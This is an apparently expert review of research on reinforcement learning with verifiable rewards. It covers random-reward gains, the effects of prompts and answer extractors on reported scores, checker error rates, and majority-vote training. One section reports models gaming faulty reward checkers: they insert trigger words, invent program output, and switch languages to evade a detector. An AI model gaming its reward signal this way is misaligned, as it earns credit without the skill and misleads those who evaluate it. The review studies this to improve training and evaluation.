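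Runs that reached high accuracy also often lost it. Of the 96 mid-training runs, 35 reached 50% at one of the scheduled tests, but only 15 ended at or above that level. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues used ground-truth rewards for 50 steps and random rewards for the remaining 450. One run reached 90.5% at step 100 and ended at 3.0%. In Shao and colleagues' Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs, by contrast, accuracy stayed high after it rose. If random updates tend to settle in high-accuracy states, as the random-walk explanation proposes, they don't do so in every model and setup.

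### Why OLMo looked flat in 2025

In 2025, Shao and colleagues found no gain from random rewards in the finished OLMo 2 7B. The closest checkpoint in the newer study, from the end of mid-training, also showed no gain on average. Over 32 runs on real word problems, its average accuracy fell from about 20.5% to 14.0%. Only three runs gained more than 10 points, so a single run would miss such a gain about nine times in ten. The largest average gain came from a checkpoint 45 billion tokens earlier, which Shao and colleagues didn't test.

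The tests also differed. OLMo 2 7B started at 9.0% on the competition problems in MATH-500, while the newer study used simple word problems. OLMo's mid-training data contain similar word problems, including the GSM8K training questions. The model could not have memorized the new questions, but it had practiced the method they require, so random updates could strengthen a useful skill.

The training procedures also differed. Shao and colleagues used 128 rollouts per update, while Mao and colleagues used four. Averaging over fewer random rewards makes the raw update more than five times as noisy, before the optimizer rescales it. Mao and colleagues also used a learning rate 60 times higher, although the two rates aren't directly comparable because their study trained only small matrices added to a frozen network. Noisier training could explain why the OLMo results varied so widely, with a few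 excellent runs and many failures. Applying both procedures to the same checkpoint and evaluating the results on both tests would show how much each difference matters.

### What mid-training changes

Mid-training changed both OLMo's data and its learning rate, so the checkpoint study can't show which change made the model responsive. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) changed the data directly to find out why reinforcement learning with correct rewards worked so much better on Qwen2.5-3B than on Llama 3.2 3B.

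Under GRPO, the Qwen model's correct responses grew steadily longer and its scores rose on several tests. The Llama model typically began its responses with a boxed answer and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. Its scores improved only slightly, except on GSM8K, where they fell.

Wang and colleagues then trained the Llama base model on another 20 billion tokens before reinforcement learning. Mathematical web pages from MegaMath-Web-Pro greatly improved the results of reinforcement learning. FineMath-4plus helped only a little, and the model still began with a boxed answer and repeated itself. Adding worked solutions with long reasoning brought further gains but made reinforcement learning unstable, with sudden drops in accuracy and sharp increases in response length.

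More mid-training also led to larger gains from reinforcement learning. Base models with 70 billion and 100 billion tokens of mid-training had similar scores, but the second improved more. The two early OLMo checkpoints also had equal scores but responded differently to reinforcement learning. Both results suggest that a model's accuracy alone does not reliably predict its response to training.

Wang and colleagues trained Llama on 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical web text, then on 20 billion tokens that included worked solutions. After reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter version trained on long reasoning performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B. Llama's weak response to reinforcement learning was therefore not fixed by its architecture or size. Some of the improvement may come from greater familiarity with the tests, because worked solutions derived from datasets such as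 MATH and GSM8K helped more than those from general web documents.

These experiments used correct rewards, so they show how mid-training can make a model receptive to reinforcement learning, but not whether it makes random rewards work. Researchers could test this by training the original Llama 3.2 3B and its mid-trained versions with random rewards, using newly written test problems and enough runs to compare averages. If only the mid-trained versions improved on average, the added training would have to be the cause, since the models share the same architecture and original pretraining.

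## How prompts and answer scoring inflate gains

A model's score depends on its weights, its prompt and the program that scores its answers. Researchers can measure the effects of the prompt and the scoring program without training, by running the same model with another prompt or scoring the same responses differently. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, changing the prompt can add almost as many points as 300 steps of training with random rewards.

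### One model, five prompts

Shao and colleagues tested the untrained model with five prompts. A chat prompt usually has a system message with general instructions, followed by a user message with the question. The official Qwen prompt uses the system message to ask for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer. The SimpleRL-Zoo prompt, from another reinforcement-learning project, puts the same request in the user message. The "Sober" prompt comes from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which calls for more standardized evaluation. It gives longer instructions for writing the final line in a fixed form.

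Shao and colleagues wrote the other two prompts themselves. One puts the words "Math Problem:" before the question and doesn't mention a box. The other precedes the question with a long passage of "lorem ipsum", the meaningless Latin typesetters use as filler.

| Prompt | MATH-500 accuracy | Responses with a readable answer | Accuracy among readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official Qwen | 49.4% | 78.9% | 62.6% |
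| "Math Problem:" | 55.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Sober | 61.6% | 93.1% | 66.2% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 63.2% | 85.4% | 74.0% |
| Latin filler | 68.8% | 84.1% | 81.8% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, on the assumption that an unreadable answer always counts as wrong.

The official prompt gave the lowest score. Moving its request into the user message and using a generic system message instead raised accuracy by 13.8 points. The Latin filler raised it by 19.4 points, about 90% of the gain from random rewards.

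Better formatting doesn't explain how the prompts rank in accuracy. The Sober prompt produced the most readable answers but ranked third. The "Math Problem:" prompt produced fewer readable answers than the official one but scored 6.4 points higher. The Latin filler raised the share of readable answers by only 5.2 points, so most of its 19.4-point gain in accuracy must come from better answers.

The filler contains no mathematics, so the model can't have learned a method from it. The filler may have steered the model away from something it tends to do after the official prompt, such as repeating itself, but this can't be determined from the scores alone. Shao and colleagues also found that random text doesn't always help, so the 68.8% is the result of one successful passage, and other filler could do much worse.

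### The chat template

Prompts can also contain instructions that the experimenter did not write. When a conversation has no system message, the chat template for Qwen2.5-Math adds the official one. Shao and colleagues note that this happens in the code for *A Sober Look*, which supplies no system message. Its Qwen2.5-Math models therefore received the request for a boxed answer twice, once in the official system message and once in the paper's own prompt.

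When Wu and colleagues removed the template, the untrained model scored 72.2%, slightly above the 70.8% it reached after training on random rewards. By this measure, the training only brought the model back to a score it could already get without the template.

The template may not explain the whole gap between 49.4% and 72.2%, because the two groups also used different software and settings. Part of the 72.2% may also come from memorization, since the model answered truncated test questions more accurately without the template.

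### Low starting scores in published papers

In May 2025, Chandak and colleagues argued that low starting scores were a common problem. Their essay examined seven widely discussed papers on reinforcement learning, including three on rewarding a model for its own confidence, one on training with a single example, and *Spurious Rewards*. In most of them, the untrained model scored well below the figure in Qwen's official releases or in *A Sober Look*. In several, even the trained model scored below the higher of those two figures.

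They took Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score on MATH-500, 64.3%, from *A Sober Look*. Ameya Prabhu is an author of both works, but two papers by other groups report similar scores, 63.6% and 64.8%. With this starting score, the gain is 6.5 points instead of 21.4 for random rewards, and 14.2 instead of 29.1 for ground-truth rewards.

When Shao and colleagues trained the same model on a single example, its accuracy rose by 26.0 points, from 49.4% to 75.4%. Measured from the higher starting score of 64.3%, the gain would be 11.1 points.

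Chandak and colleagues suggest that the low scores may come from unusual sampling temperatures, short limits on response length, unfamiliar answer formats, and programs that fail to find the answer. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt can also help a base model follow the format. They concede that comparing a trained model without such examples to an untrained model with them is not entirely fair, but argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a prompt change that requires no training.

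Some of the official figures are not directly comparable. Qwen's 55.4% is for the full MATH collection with worked examples in the prompt, while Shao and colleagues used MATH-500 without examples. A starting score of 49.4% looks only a little low next to Qwen's figure.

A bigger weakness is that the essay compares trained models in one setup with untrained models in another. The better setup might also have raised the trained models' scores, and if it raised them equally, the gain would be unchanged. An equal rise is unlikely, since adding the same 14.9 points to the ground-truth result would give 93.4%, but only testing both models in the same setup can settle this.

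### The response from Shao and colleagues

An experiment in the June 2025 version of *Spurious Rewards* comes closest to an answer. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each of the five prompts, using ground-truth, format and random rewards. Each run lasted about 150 steps and used the same prompt for training and testing.

After training, the models with the official, "Math Problem:" and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts reached similar accuracy, but the gains depend heavily on the prompt. With ground-truth rewards, the model with the official prompt reached 78.2% at step 150, a gain of 28.8 points. If the SimpleRL-Zoo run ended at the same level, it gained only 15.0 points. In a post that accompanied the paper, the Spurious Rewards team describes its results as robust across prompts, which is fair only for the final scores.

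This result supports the essay's criticism, because a better prompt raised the starting score more than the final score. Spurious Rewards acknowledges that papers that use different prompts can report different starting scores, which makes their absolute numbers harder to compare. It suggests that a good prompt brings out some of the same behavior as reinforcement learning, but that training can bring out more.

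The two groups disagree less than the essay's title, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, suggests. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he had already accepted that much small-scale, open RLVR work was partly about formatting. The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* makes a similar concession about gains from random rewards, but still attributes them to clipping rather than the choice of prompt.

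### Random rewards as a test of the algorithm

Chen and colleagues say that Oertell and colleagues attribute the gains to "algorithmic heuristics and evaluation artifacts". The experiments by Oertell and colleagues mainly support the role of heuristics. These are practical shortcuts, such as clipping and dividing by the group's standard deviation, that can push training away from the direction that would raise the average reward.

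Oertell and colleagues tested four algorithms with random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The two simpler ones, RLOO and REBEL, left accuracy flat. RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others. REBEL adjusts the relative probabilities of two responses to match the difference in their rewards.

The other two were PPO and GRPO, and GRPO improved the model with one seed but made it worse with another. The accuracy figures can't rule out that a scoring problem contributed to this difference. For example, the model may have learned to box its answers with one seed and stopped doing so with the other.

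To remove language and scoring from the problem, Oertell and colleagues also used a two-armed bandit, a task in which a program repeatedly chooses between two options. Both options gave the same average reward. The standard REINFORCE algorithm did not shift toward either option, but GRPO drifted toward whichever was more likely to be chosen at the start.

The bandit has no prompt, leaked questions or answer extractor, so none of these can explain its drift. The drift shows that GRPO can favor likely choices without useful rewards, as the clipping explanation predicts, but not that this bias is large enough to produce the gain on MATH-500.

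Oertell and colleagues note that the effect appears only with particular models and settings, such as Qwen base models with a chat template. This fits the template result, but it is much weaker evidence of a scoring problem than directly comparing two scores for the same responses.

### Scoring the same responses twice

In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) generated responses from base models and from versions of them that other groups had trained with verifiable rewards, then scored each response with two kinds of answer extractor.

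The models had trained on mathematics, but the main tests were multiple-choice questions on other subjects. MMLU contains exam questions from many fields, MMLU-Pro is a harder version with more answer choices, and ARC-Challenge covers school science. Researchers often treat gains on such tests as evidence that reasoning learned in mathematics transfers to other subjects.

Lyu copied one set of extractors from public evaluation code and wrote another, called the fixed extractor. It accepts a letter in a LaTeX box or a clear statement in the text, such as a letter after "the answer is". If it finds no answer, it counts the response as wrong. With *h* for a public extractor and ω for the fixed one, the two gains are

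$$g_{\mathrm{rep}}=\mathrm{acc}(\mathrm{RL},h)-\mathrm{acc}(\mathrm{base},h),\qquad g_{\mathrm{fix}}=\mathrm{acc}(\mathrm{RL},\omega)-\mathrm{acc}(\mathrm{base},\omega).$$

The format gain is the difference between them, and the format share is

$$\frac{g_{\mathrm{rep}}-g_{\mathrm{fix}}}{g_{\mathrm{rep}}}.$$

One ARC-Challenge question asks for the average speed of a girl who runs 100 meters. The correct option is B, 5 m/s. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the version trained by the SimpleRL-Zoo project both chose B, but the base model gave its answer in a sentence and the trained model put the letter in a box. An extractor that reads only boxes marks the base model wrong and the trained model right.

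The next table shows the apparent gain on 500 ARC-Challenge questions. Every row uses the same responses, and the prompt for both models included an instruction to box their answers.

| Extractor | Where it looks for the answer | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| MATH code and Open-Reasoner-Zero | The last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | A box or a clear statement in the text | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | A box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
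| simple-evals | A line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |

By Lyu's measure, 20.8 of the 30.6 points (68%) are format gain. The remaining 9.8 points probably still overstate the improvement, because the fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's responses, compared with seven of the trained model's. The Qwen2.5-Math extractor found the correct letter in 43 of those 56, often because the model had copied out the whole option on its own line. With these included, the base model scored 87.0% and the trained model 88.0%.

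An extractor can also hide a gain. The simple-evals extractor looks for an "Answer:" line, which neither of Lyu's prompts requested, and it often scored trained models zero because they boxed their answers instead.

### The 82% result

Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain on the three multiple-choice tests was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the fixed extractor. Two of the models were trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one from Qwen2.5-7B and one from Mistral-7B. Lyu calculates that 82% of the reported gain was format gain, with a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 87%.

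The cause was a change in where the models wrote their answers. Including two further model pairs, 26.6% of the base models' responses that the fixed extractor could read contained a box, compared with 58.3% of the trained models'. The gap was wider on questions where neither model reached the length limit (34.7% and 81.9%), so responses cut off at the limit don't explain it.

Because Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, the result could depend on its rules. As a check, two language models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, read 2,720 responses and recorded the final answer in each. They received the question and its options, but not the correct answer or the name of the model that wrote the response. They agreed on 98.2% of the responses, and Claude Opus 5.5 resolved the disagreements.

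By these readings, the format share was 77%. The readers found some answers that the fixed extractor had missed, and these were correct more often for the trained models (52.2%) than for the base models (39.1%), which gave training slightly more credit. The sample was too small to show whether 77% and 82% really differ. All three readers came from one company, and no person checked the responses, but the readers agreed closely with the fixed extractor, so a serious error in its rules is unlikely.

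The figure also depends on which results are combined. Lyu included only cases in which a public extractor showed a clearly positive gain and the fixed extractor could read enough responses from both models. In the ARC-Challenge example, this rule includes the extractors that gave 30.6 points and excludes those that gave 1.0 and −1.8, so it tends to select cases with a large format gain. When Lyu included every case with a nonzero reported gain, the share fell to 75%, so the selection raises the share but doesn't produce the main result.

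### Where the format gain disappears

The 82% figure applies to a particular set of models, prompts and extractors. Of the 46 results that Lyu combined, 35 came from two extractors that read only the last boxed answer. Lyu chose to apply both extractors to the three multiple-choice tests, which the extractors' original code doesn't evaluate. With the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, which also reads answer letters in the text, the format share was 56%.

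The two main prompts were also Lyu's own. The format share was 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed letter and 86% when it did not. In an earlier pilot, which had its own request for a box in the system message, the format share was only 31% for one pair of base and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B models on MMLU. The base model gave no readable answer in 45% of its responses, and the trained model in 24%. When both gave an answer, they were about equally accurate, at 55.8% and 56.7%.

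In the pilot, training mostly taught the model to state an answer at all. This isn't format gain under Lyu's definition, because the untrained model's responses contained no answer to find. The change helps users, but it isn't evidence that the model became better at choosing the right option.

All four pairs came from related SimpleRL projects, and the three Qwen pairs supplied 98.5% of the reported gain. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with a different method, DAPO, the format share was only 2.1% (confidence interval −18.5% to 19.9%). The base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked, so training could add little by teaching it to do so. With only one such pair, the lower share could be due to the model's size, the training method or some other difference.

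Lyu also didn't reproduce the gains that the SimpleRL-Zoo project published. That project used a different prompt and a scoring script, based on the Qwen2.5-Math code, that can read answer letters outside a box, so the 82% doesn't estimate how much of its published gains came from format. The same problem could affect other results. In 18 recent model releases, Lyu found 17 multiple-choice results on subjects outside the training domain, 13 of which depended on extracting an answer from generated text.

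On mathematics questions with open answers, the format gain was close to zero when the extractor read the last boxed answer. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, 96% to 97% of readable responses had a boxed answer both before and after training. This result may not hold for every scorer. Lyu cites a 2026 study by Chang, Zhang and Wu in which most of the gain measured by a strict scorer on tasks like those used in training came from its scores catching up with those of a more lenient scorer.

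The requested answer format can also affect the solution itself. Alibaba's Qwen Pilot (2026) found that asking a base model to write "Answer:" instead of using its familiar boxed format made reinforcement learning less stable. In such cases, more lenient scoring won't recover all the performance lost to the unfamiliar format.

### What scoring can explain on MATH-500

A better extractor could add at most 21.1 percentage points to the original MATH-500 result, because 21.1% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to the official prompt had no readable answer. If all of those responses contained the correct answer, accuracy would rise from 49.4% to 70.5%, close to the 70.8% reached after training on random rewards.

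But these responses are very unlikely to have all contained correct answers. If they were correct as often as the readable ones, the score would be 62.6%, a gain of 13.2 points. Even this is probably too high. Lyu's mathematics results suggest that these models nearly always box an answer when they produce one. Many of the unreadable responses may therefore have no answer, perhaps because the model repeated itself until it reached its length limit. A better prompt or further training could fix those, but a better extractor couldn't.

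The choice of prompt makes a larger difference. The next table compares the final scores from Shao and colleagues' training runs with four starting scores for the untrained model.

| Reward | Final score | Gain from 49.4% (official prompt) | Gain from 64.3% (*A Sober Look*) | Gain from 68.8% (Latin filler) | Gain from 72.2% (no template) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 6.3 |
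| Majority vote | 76.5% | 27.1 | 12.2 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| Incorrect label | 73.5% | 24.1 | 9.2 | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| Random | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 | 2.0 | −1.4 |
| Format | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 | −5.6 | −9.0 |

Only the first column of gains compares a model before and after training under the same conditions. The others show how much of each final score was reachable without training, so they are not corrected estimates of the gains. They may also understate the gains from training, because choosing the best prompt by its MATH-500 score uses the test answers, as keeping the best of several training runs would.

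Given those limits, the random-reward result in the table is poor evidence of new mathematical skill, because the untrained model could match or nearly match it with the right prompt. The ground-truth run still finished 6.3 points, or about 32 problems, above the untrained model's highest score, so correct rewards probably added something that none of these prompts could bring out.

Other controlled comparisons are also consistent with both effects. Lyu describes two 2026 studies that gave the original and trained models the same prompt format and found that part of the gain remained. In another study, Wang and Heckel first used additional reinforcement learning to adapt every model to the test's format and style. Most of the gap between the base models and their fine-tuned versions then disappeared, including for SimpleRL-Zoo models.

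Prompts and scoring can explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B had so much room to improve from 49.4%, but not why its accuracy rose when the prompt and scorer stayed the same and rewards were assigned at random. Something in the training still had to move the model toward the better answers it could already produce with other prompts.

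## When rewards are only partly wrong

The 2025 experiments used deliberately useless rewards. In ordinary training, most rewards are right, and the errors come from faulty checkers and answer keys. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. Rule-based mathematics checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, often because of notation. In one audit, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Language models that act as judges tend to accept too many responses, and some have approved a response consisting of a single colon.

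### How checker errors weaken the signal

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that a checker accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one 0, these rates are also the average rewards for correct and wrong answers. The difference between them is

$$J=\mathbb{E}[r\mid\text{correct}]-\mathbb{E}[r\mid\text{wrong}]=\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}.$$

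| Checker | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Flawed but useful | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Inverted | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500 that put a rule-based checker at about 0.90 and a language-model checker at about 0.50.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation σ of the rewards, so the average advantage of a correct answer is about *J*/σ higher than that of a wrong answer. When half the rollouts are correct, this gap is 2 with a perfect checker and about 1.4 with the flawed checker in the table.

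Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies over a whole run. In their simplest model, *p* is the probability of a wrong answer to a question, η is the learning rate, and

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines the direction of change. The share of wrong answers falls toward zero if *J* is positive and rises toward one if it is negative. If *J* is zero, the share doesn't change on average. A smaller positive *J* slows learning but leads to the same result, and at *J* = 0.5 training takes roughly twice as many steps.

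Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with artificial reward errors. Accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative. But real training runs end before a model that learns slowly can catch up. Gupta and Joshi report that the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. At a *J* of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors rejected correct programs and 14.6 when most accepted wrong ones, so the result depends on the kind of error as well as on *J*.

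### Why Qwen seems to break the rule

Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy even though a coin toss has a *J* of zero. If every label is wrong, correct answers earn nothing and some wrong ones earn 1, so *J* is negative and the result should be worse than with random rewards, but accuracy rose in that run too.

*J* measures only how well the reward distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones, and the equation leaves out other ways accuracy can change. Rad and colleagues assume small steps, for which clipping has no first-order effect, and they treat the noise from sampling a few rollouts as a separate term with no preferred direction. The equation also describes one question at a time, so it doesn't account for habits that spread across questions, such as writing code or finishing with a boxed answer. If such a habit helps, accuracy can rise even though the reward carries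 no information about correctness.

A *J* of zero does not reliably help Qwen models either. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B learned nothing when Lv and others reversed the rewards on half of the training questions.

### Random errors and errors a model can exploit

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Systematic errors depend on some feature of the response, which the model can learn to produce or avoid. It can't learn to cause random errors because they depend only on whether the answer is correct.

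Models can tolerate many random errors. When Lv and others reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which leaves a *J* of 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on graduate-level science questions. The model's best validation score rose from 0.540 before training to 0.600 with clean rewards and 0.603 with 30% noise. This small gain in one model is weak evidence for a general threshold. Lv and others also found that Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with only 30% of questions reversed, although a *J* of 0.4 should only slow learning.

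Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a perfect checker is easy to write, and added faults to the checker one at a time. The table gives accuracy on new sums after training. Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2% when sampled at the training temperature.

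| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Rewarding the word "Certainly" stopped the models from improving further, because every response earned full reward once they used it. Rewarding the word "python" made them lose abilities they already had. They began to write programs with invented output, and one model gave −33.054 instead of 79.637 for the sum above.

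Shao and colleagues had rewarded the same word, and Qwen2.5-Math became more accurate. Egashira and colleagues offer a measure that helps to explain the difference. For a trigger *t*, they take the responses *Sₜ* that contain it and average the advantages *A\** that a perfect checker would give them:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y).$$

If *C* is positive, responses with the trigger are better than average, so rewarding it reinforces mostly sound responses. If *C* is negative and the trigger is common, training makes a harmful habit more common. The phrases "to the result" and "reason step by" each appeared in about 12% of responses before training. Rewarding "to the result", which had a positive *C*, led to a final accuracy of about 68%, while rewarding "reason step by", which had a negative *C*, led to about 2% because the model repeated its instructions.

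A checker's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide. The rate can also change during training even if the checker doesn't. When the checker accepted near misses, its FPR rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, which left *J* close to zero.

False rejections did less damage because models learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

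Egashira and colleagues chose faults that are easy to find, and faults in practice may be harder to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used weak unit tests that let some wrong programs pass. Models from three families did not produce more of those programs as training continued, and Gupta and Joshi report almost no effect on held-out accuracy. Still, nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs.

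### Wrong answer keys

A wrong label stays the same every time its question comes up, so a model can learn to match it. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* rechecked the "incorrect" labels from Shao and colleagues' experiments and removed 16.4% of them. Many of the removed labels were valid answers missing from the original key, or the right answer written in another form.

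When trained on the remaining 12,769 wrong labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B finished 9.0 points below a run with clean labels on MATH-500 and 10.0 below on AIME, about the same as with a format reward. It still beat its starting accuracy on single attempts, so wrong labels can produce a gain, and the paper goes too far in calling the earlier findings invalid. The original gap between correct and incorrect labels was smaller, at 5.0 points, probably in part because some of the labels treated as incorrect were actually correct. The new runs also used a learning rate ten times higher, so they don't isolate the effect of cleaning the labels.

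The damage grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 points when all were. Gupta and Joshi classify these labels as errors that a model can't exploit. That fits poorly with what happened during training, when the model earned 149% more reward from the wrong labels than from the right ones because the wrong labels were answers it already favored.

Using random whole numbers as labels was much worse and pushed accuracy below the starting level. A correct answer almost never matches such a label, and a wrong answer that does match gets a very large advantage, so these labels are not equivalent to coin-flip rewards.

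### Llama and unfamiliar tasks

*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether only Qwen tolerates bad rewards, or whether any model does on a task it already does well. A different group did the audit of Qwen for leaked questions. The table compares MATH-500 with Operation, a set of reasoning-test questions that neither model showed signs of having memorized.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MATH-500 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Operation |
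|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8% | 27.2% | 32.5% | 60.4% |
| Correct | 71.0% | 82.4% | 38.6% | 76.0% |
| Random | 57.5% | 53.6% | 26.8% | 69.2% |
| Incorrect | 57.0% | 60.8% | 26.4% | 70.0% |
| Majority vote | 69.4% | 56.4% | 37.7% | 67.2% |

Correct rewards gave the best result in every column. Random rewards lowered Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 but raised it on Operation, so the effect doesn't depend on the model family alone. The group proposes that bad rewards work where a model already has a high pass@k. Starting accuracy predicts the results less well. Qwen began at 45.2% on BBH, another reasoning test, and lost 12.5 points with random rewards. On Operation, Llama gained 8.4 points from format rewards and 8.8 from random rewards, so better formatting may explain much of the gain from random rewards.

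### Training on the model's own votes, or on one example

Some methods, such as rewarding low entropy, don't need an answer key. Zuo and others introduced test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which applies a majority-vote reward to the test questions themselves, without using their answers. TTRL updates its labels as the model changes, whereas Shao and colleagues fixed theirs before training.

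One-example training uses a single problem throughout, with a correct label. The model still writes many different responses to the problem, so GRPO can compare them.

Both methods consistently helped Qwen models in Shao and colleagues' tests but mostly failed on Llama and OLMo models. Wrong labels can't explain the failures of one-example training, since its only label is right. More likely, one problem is enough to bring out a skill a model already has but not to teach a new one.

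Later results for Llama are less bleak. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* trained models on eight problems and recorded when the training reward came within 1% of its maximum. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached that point after 302 steps, having gained 29.7 points on MATH-500. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct reached it after 55 steps, having gained 10.8. Llama had apparently memorized the eight answers before it learned much that applied to other problems. But a Llama base model did improve from few examples, noisy labels and majority votes among its own answers after it was given extra mathematical pretraining and fine-tuned on written-out reasoning.

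TTRL can also work on Llama. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2026) used it to raise Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score on MATH-500 from 48.6% to 63.7%. They asked Llama for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer, while Shao and colleagues gave it only the question and started from 36.8%. Some of the failures to transfer may therefore come from the setup.

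### Answers of middling frequency

Voting can give mostly accurate rewards even when the winning answer is wrong. Suppose that 6 of 64 responses agree on a wrong answer, 2 give the right one, and the other 56 are scattered among different wrong answers. Those 56 correctly get a reward of zero, so 87.5% of the rewards are accurate, but all six responses that get a positive reward are wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a TTRL run in which only 37% of the first labels were correct but 92% of the rewards were.

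To find the source of such false rewards, Yu and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question and grouped the answers by how often each appeared. Common answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong. Answers that appeared moderately often could be either, and Yu and colleagues identify these as the main source. On 933 AIME problems, whether an answer was right was fairly predictable if it appeared at most 5 times or at least 45 times.

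GRPO then gives the doubtful labels extra weight. If 6 of 64 responses match the label, each gets an advantage of +3.11, compared with +0.58 if 48 match. A larger advantage for rare successes makes sense when the answer key is correct, but when the label comes from a vote, it means each matching response gets more weight when fewer responses agree. Summed over the matching responses, the advantage is still smaller with 6 matches (about 18.7) than with 48 (about 27.7), but the gap is much narrower than the 6 against 48 that a fixed advantage of +1 would give.

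Their remedy, DDRL, has three parts:

1. It keeps 32 of the 64 responses. At most half come from the majority answer, and the rest are those with the rarest answers.
2. It gives every match an advantage of +1 and every other response −1.
3. After reinforcement learning, it fine-tunes the model on new responses that agree with the majority.

| Model | Before training | TTRL | DDRL |
|---|---|---|---|
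| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 23.0% | 45.9% | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.7% | 63.9% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.4% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 25.5% | 35.3% | 39.8% |

These are averages over AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500. DDRL beat TTRL on all four models. The largest improvement was on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, where the frequency filter added only 0.2 points, the fixed advantages 0.9 and the fine-tuning 5.9. On Llama, the filter accounted for 3.4 of the 4.5 points gained. Its effect may vary partly because it removes other answers of middling frequency but still rewards the majority answer when that answer's frequency is also middling. The Qwen scores also come from tests that these models had partly memorized.

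Voting has a further weakness in long runs, because the model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

### Do the Qwen results excuse careless labels?

Even for Qwen, correct labels gave the best results in nearly every comparison. Wu and colleagues found that on newly generated arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily only with correct rewards.

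Ordinary human mistakes in training data also hurt performance. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* found errors in 372 of 600 training examples from BIRD, a set of questions that a model must turn into database queries. Five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected examples than on the originals.

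A developer with a limited budget can reasonably accept some random errors and put more effort into finding faults that a model could exploit. It is less certain how many random errors are safe, because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review used a Qwen model, and Qwen models have tolerated bad rewards unusually well.

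## How to test a claimed gain

When a paper reports that reinforcement learning raised a model's accuracy, and both the base and trained models are available, seven checks can help a reader decide whether the trained model has become more skilled. The table lists them roughly from least to most demanding. The first needs only saved responses, the next three need the existing models, and the last three need new training runs.

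| Check | Explanation it tests | Result that counts against a gain in skill | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Re-score saved responses with one extractor | The trained model puts its answers where the scorer looks | The gain shrinks or disappears | Answers the base model never got to state |
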